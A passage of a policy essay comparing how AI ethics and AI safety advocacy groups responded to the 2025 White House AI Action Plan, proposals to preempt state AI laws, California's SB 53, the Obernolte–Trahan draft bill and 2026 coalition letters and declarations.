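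AI Now's launch statement doesn't list whom the organisers invited, so a safety group's absence doesn't show that it refused. Safety groups may be missing because the coalition warned about unsafe AI in schools, hospitals and workplaces but did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Timing may also have mattered, since ARI and the Future of Life Institute had both sent the administration proposals and had reason to see what it adopted before condemning the result.

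Safety advocates weren't necessarily kinder to the industry. Before the White House plan came out, the Future of Life Institute's policy director criticised AI companies' lobbying in Washington and called on them to make it consistent with their public statements on safety (Brakel, *The White House AI Action Plan*). AI Now made a similar complaint. Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, which had run the petition against the moratorium with ARI, signed the People's plan.

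### How the two groups responded

Many safety advocates were relieved. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* describes expectations beforehand as "rock bottom" and quotes ARI's Carson calling the plan "cautiously promising". In ARI's statement, Carson said the plan could help the government understand "the big risks frontier models create for the public", though he objected to its treatment of state safeguards. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists ARI proposals the White House took up, including biosecurity, interpretability research and testing models for national security risks.

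Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told the newsletter Transformer that parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction" but that the plan missed an opportunity to discuss loss of control. Transformer noted that companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models.

The most detailed response came from the Center for AI Safety, whose *AI Safety Newsletter #60* called the safety measures "a great step in the right direction" and much better than the administration's earlier rhetoric had suggested. But the newsletter raised concerns about who would decide which state laws were burdensome, particularly if frontier AI companies were asked. It called the plan's view of ideological bias partisan, citing the changes to NIST's framework. It also warned that exporting American AI could give malicious actors dangerous capabilities and that a race with China for dominance would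 create its own risks.

The ethics groups were far more hostile. West said the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*. In *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), EPIC accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment. It also objected to the review of the Federal Trade Commission's cases because it feared the review would put business interests ahead of consumer protection.

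The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) gives some support to West's charge, since most of the praise it collects comes from companies and trade associations, including Meta and Palantir. It also includes a statement from Anthropic, which requests "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks". Industry approval suggests that companies expected little inconvenience from the measures safety advocates liked, but it doesn't prove that industry wrote the plan.

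The two groups were divided on the plan as a whole but disagreed less about its individual measures. Carson, the Center for AI Safety and EPIC all objected to the pressure on state laws. The Center for AI Safety also agreed with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a signer of the People's plan, on the changes to NIST's framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the White House plan "highly unbalanced" but welcomed its support for AI evaluations. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Public Knowledge, another signer, credited the plan with "small steps in the right direction" on evaluations and research.

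The two sides differed most in how much they had gained. Safety advocates had feared that the administration would ignore frontier risks, but it adopted several of their proposals. The plan gave ethics advocates some research on job losses, retraining for workers and better ways to detect fake evidence in court, but no new protection against discrimination or workplace surveillance. It also threatened rules they already had, and testing whether models could help people make bioweapons was unlikely to make up for that.

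They also differed over how to talk to the Trump administration. Carson argued that America needed public trust "to lead on AI". Amba Kak, who runs AI Now with West, rejected the competitive framing. According to AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, she predicted that the White House would answer advocates' questions about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" The Center for AI Safety was closer to Kak on framing, though its concern was international security.

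### The letter of 23 July

Demand Progress and 142 other groups sent Trump a letter on the day the White House plan appeared, according to Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025). They opposed the "reported inclusion" of a provision preempting state AI laws. They attacked a "total immunity provision" that would stop states from enforcing those laws, but the published plan only made some federal funding depend on them. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress called this a "zombie AI moratorium", though she said her organisation was still reviewing the text. The comparison had some basis, since Cruz had also used federal money to pressure states, but it overstated the White House's proposal.

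The Demand Progress letter repeated much of the version sent to senators in June, including its warnings about discrimination and biological weapons. The signers added an argument meant for Trump, that preemption would contradict his administration's memorandum on "high-impact" AI. That memorandum sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, so a president could keep it and still oppose state rules for companies without contradiction. Their stronger argument, close to Carson's, was that people would gain the benefits of AI only if they had a reason to trust it, and that holding companies accountable had helped earlier technologies spread.

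| Group | People's AI Action Plan, launch list | Demand Progress letter, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Yes | No |
| DAIR | Yes | Yes |
| Data & Society | Yes | Yes |
| EPIC | Yes | Yes |
| ARI | No | No |
| Encode AI | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No | No |

Three ethics groups signed the People's AI Action Plan, but Encode AI was the only one of the four safety groups to do so. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League had not signed the June letter, but given their support for the People's plan, they were probably not content with the White House's approach to state laws.

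ARI's absence is more surprising because it had signed both of Demand Progress's earlier letters. It may have preferred to respond on its own, but the wording had also changed. In June the signers had ruled out every version of "this AI moratorium", the one in the budget bill. In July the signers wrote that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". ARI's position was more conditional. MacKenzie described the funding condition as the kind of proposal ARI had opposed "without adequate federal AI safeguards".

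## The proposal to trade state AI laws for federal safety rules

ARI's position did not specify which federal safeguards would be adequate. In October 2025, Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's "woke AI" order while working in the administration, proposed some in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Under his proposal, Congress would require a few disclosures from AI companies and, in return, block some state AI laws for three years. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, then urged safety advocates to seek a stronger version of the deal.

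### What Ball offered each group

Ball wrote his proposal as a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Any company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it tested for catastrophic risks and when it would stop training or releasing a model. Ball defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, serious crimes committed by a model, or a model's escape from control. Companies with very popular language models, or models made for children, would also publish a description of how those models were meant to behave.

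The proposal would have barred states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. States could still have regulated businesses that use AI and applied general civil rights and consumer laws to everyone. Colorado would probably have lost its anti-discrimination duties for developers but kept those for employers, landlords and lenders. The federal disclosure duties would have outlasted the ban on state laws.

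Ball argued that states were legislating before anyone knew what good AI rules looked like, and that the common law already made AI companies liable for harm. Under his proposal, safety advocates would have traded state disclosure rules for similar federal ones, while ethics advocates would have lost state rules on discrimination by developers without getting any federal rules on discrimination.

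### SB 53, the model for the federal rules

Ball based his safety frameworks on California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects some employees who report such dangers and sets up CalCompute, a project to give researchers and start-ups access to public computing power.

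Encode AI sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project, another safety group, and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action valued CalCompute as an alternative to computing power owned by a few wealthy companies, according to its statement on the signing. Safety advocates had thus won an ally by including CalCompute in the bill, which the group wanted for its own reasons. Encode also led a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth groups in a letter to Newsom that compared AI with social media, which politicians had failed to regulate in time.

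Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also dropped independent audits, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the paper that companies should have to report any theft of model weights, but the final law required a report only if the theft led to death or injury. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

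EPIC's response to SB 53 was muted. In *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) described the bill as "a pared down version" of SB 1047 and noted that it dropped several testing and safety requirements, but they didn't criticize it for ignoring discrimination. They also reported that Newsom had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from firing anyone solely on a system's output. Newsom did sign other bills that ethics advocates could welcome, including limits on algorithmic price-fixing and on police reports written with AI. Still, a state could adopt a frontier safety law and leave workers without the protections they wanted.

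### Leicht's case for a deal

Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argued that safety advocates were misreading their victory over the moratorium. His reasoning ran as follows:

1. Voters were starting to worry about AI, but mostly about jobs and children. Few were thinking about catastrophic risks.
2. A ban on state laws with nothing in return threatened every group's favourite law, so child-safety groups, unions and safety advocates could easily oppose it together.
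3. Their demands would diverge once they had to propose laws of their own. A union worried about layoffs had no reason to back a frontier safety bill if it could get a bill about layoffs.
4. Safety advocates could try to add clauses to other groups' bills. But those groups would probably let a frontier safety clause go if that was the price of passing the rest.
5. Industry money would make such clauses still easier to remove. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had started with $100 million. It might not be able to stop a popular child-safety bill, but it could get an obscure clause cut.

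Safety advocates would therefore become minor partners in a coalition led by others. Supporters of faster AI development were also losing influence as public suspicion grew, so Leicht thought both sides should make a deal while they still could. He wanted more than Ball had offered, because California already had SB 53. He thought safety advocates would need at least light testing of models before release, or rules covering AI companies as a whole.

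The third step is the strongest, since even the signers of the People's AI Action Plan hadn't agreed on a bill. Leicht's advice on how to negotiate is weaker. He told safety advocates to keep "the standard current-harms-language" out of the deal, and suggested that groups with allies to protect could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while privately signalling to Congress that they wouldn't fight the deal. An ethics group that found out would have good reason never to sign anything with those safety groups again. Leicht accepted that his approach had a downside, but thought unity alone didn't get laws passed.

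In *A Coalition For The Future*, he reported that this "grand bargain" had dominated private conversations at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Few people he spoke to there would have refused the deal if they could simply enact it. Distrust between people who had been on opposite sides of SB 1047 was a bigger obstacle. But the conference brought together people who worked on frontier AI, and the unions and civil rights groups whose laws might be at stake appear little in his account of the negotiations.

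### Weak federal rules and the case for a minimum

The AI Now Institute warned that weak regulation could be as harmful as none, because it would "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" while companies carried on as before. It gave the example of a federal law that would require basic disclosures and bar states from requiring more, which is close to what Ball proposed. AI Now wanted outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on data collection and stronger antitrust enforcement.

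California's experience gives the warning some support. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its safety practices only in general terms. California had no realistic way to demand better. Bullock still approved of the law's light touch and thought a federal agency with power to set minimum standards could fix the problem. AI Now's objection is therefore strongest against a law like Ball's, under which companies would largely decide what their safety frameworks required.

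Safety groups mostly responded to the proposed trade by asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would protect people in states without AI laws and let California or Colorado respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But companies would still have to follow up to 50 sets of state rules, which the trade would have replaced with federal ones. Republicans who saw the state rules as the main problem had little reason to vote for a federal minimum.

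### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 19 November, before anyone had published the text of the proposal, more than 250 organisations objected in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the text was still secret five days later.

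AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC signed, as did the safety groups Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Much of the wording came from Demand Progress's earlier letters. In response to Ball's reliance on existing law, the signers argued that preemption would often make it nearly impossible to find out how an AI system worked, and that state regulators need this information to enforce even general laws on negligence or discrimination. For example, someone turned down for a job may have a good legal claim but no way to learn that software was the reason.

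ARI didn't sign, but it publicised a separate letter from 290 state lawmakers opposing preemption in the defence bill. Congress passed the bill in December without preemption.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband (BEAD) money from states that have them. In the order, Trump criticised Colorado's AI discrimination law. He asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state child-safety laws, but he made no such exception for laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

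While the order was still a draft, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote that withholding broadband money would "punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards" (Matsui, 2025). Ethics and safety advocates had both objected in July to a weaker form of this pressure in the AI Action Plan. The order threatened state laws without giving either group binding federal rules in exchange.

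### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first serious version of the bargain in Congress. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements.

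The draft offered safety advocates far more than Ball had. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors, who would regularly check how companies managed catastrophic risks. Legislators had cut audits from SB 53, and the AI Action Plan had omitted them. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But he criticised its weak protection for whistleblowers and found it unclear what would happen to a company that ignored its auditor.

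This counts against Leicht's doubt that "warning shots" would raise the political profile of frontier safety. Bullock traces a change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trahan gave that announcement as a reason for supporting the bill. The bill offered a better deal to safety advocates who had turned down one like Ball's.

Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The clause used the phrase "specifically regulating", which appeared in no existing federal law, so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. Trahan's office said the bill would override California's law on disclosing training data as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace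 state laws on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones and leave other state laws alone. He believed an overwhelming majority of safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral.

In such a trade, safety advocates would give up laws they had campaigned for themselves. Under Ball's proposal, their gains would have come partly in exchange for laws that mattered more to ethics advocates. One-to-one preemption would leave Colorado's rules in place, so ethics advocates would have less to object to, although AI Now might still distrust auditors paid by the companies.

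Bullock's estimate may also be too optimistic about ARI. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft turned a floor for state AI rules into "a federal ceiling". That objection would also apply to one-to-one preemption. ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it didn't justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Some conservatives also opposed preemption, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

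### The letter of 16 September 2026

By September senators were negotiating an AI safety bill of their own, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that they disagreed over how far to go. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents, along with accounts from whistleblowers, and said that the most advanced systems posed "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for:

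- binding safety standards set by the government;
- mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models;
- a federal minimum that states could exceed.

All four safety groups in the earlier tables signed: ARI, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. So did Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action and Consumer Reports, which usually focus on corporate power and consumer protection. Demand Progress's 2025 letters had mentioned biological weapons as one danger among many, but now its lobbying arm signed a warning about human extinction. Public Citizen and Public Knowledge had both signed the People's AI Action Plan, so supporting that plan did not prevent groups from joining safety advocates.

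These signatures weaken Leicht's third step, because groups with other priorities had endorsed specific demands on frontier AI. But AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC did not sign. They may not have been invited, or the letter may have fallen outside their work. Four of the five did sign the November letter, which also mentioned biological weapons. The September letter, by contrast, was mainly about catastrophe and did not mention discrimination.

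The AI Now Institute had objected to such framing in a 2025 report. It criticised both "speculative doomsday predictions" and utopian promises for treating AI's advance as inevitable and the public as bystanders, and called the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". It also complained that prominent accounts of AI risk dealt with existential danger or "technically framed bias" and had little to do with people's material lives. The complaint about bias could apply to some research by ethics advocates, such as Genevieve Smith's tests of ChatGPT.

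AI Now prioritised issues people could already see, such as data centres that raise energy costs, software that sets prices and wages, and government cuts justified by AI. It wanted campaigns on these issues to reduce the industry's power, while the September signers wanted a federal government strong enough to make frontier AI safe. Both groups distrusted companies that write their own rules and wanted testing before release. But a model could be tested well enough to satisfy a safety advocate and still help an employer cut wages. Breaking up a large AI company would please AI Now, though it might leave several smaller ones racing to build the same dangerous system.

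### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) came closer to a shared programme. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it. It also makes demands about monopolies, privacy, children and company liability. Its supporters also wanted democratic consent to major changes in work, a demand close to AI Now's. The coalition drafted the 33 principles at several workshops and approved them in New Orleans, according to a Future of Life Institute press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

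The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI endorsed it, as did Public Citizen, Demand Progress's education fund, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. None of the five ethics groups appears among the organisations that signed, but founders of two of them signed as individuals. Meredith Whittaker co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation, and Marc Rotenberg founded EPIC.

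| Group | Demand Progress letter, 19 November 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Letter to the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmic Justice League | No | No | No |
| DAIR | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | No |
| EPIC | Yes | No | No |
| ARI | No | No | Yes |
| Encode AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | Yes |
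| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No | No | Yes |

The table covers only organisations. One ARI staff member and several people from the Center for AI Safety also endorsed the declaration as individuals.

The declaration shows that safety advocates, unions and consumer groups could agree on what they wanted as well as what they opposed. But principles are easier to agree on than the text of a bill, and none of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck were among the endorsers, and the coalition might have lost some of its conservatives if it had demanded protection against algorithmic discrimination.
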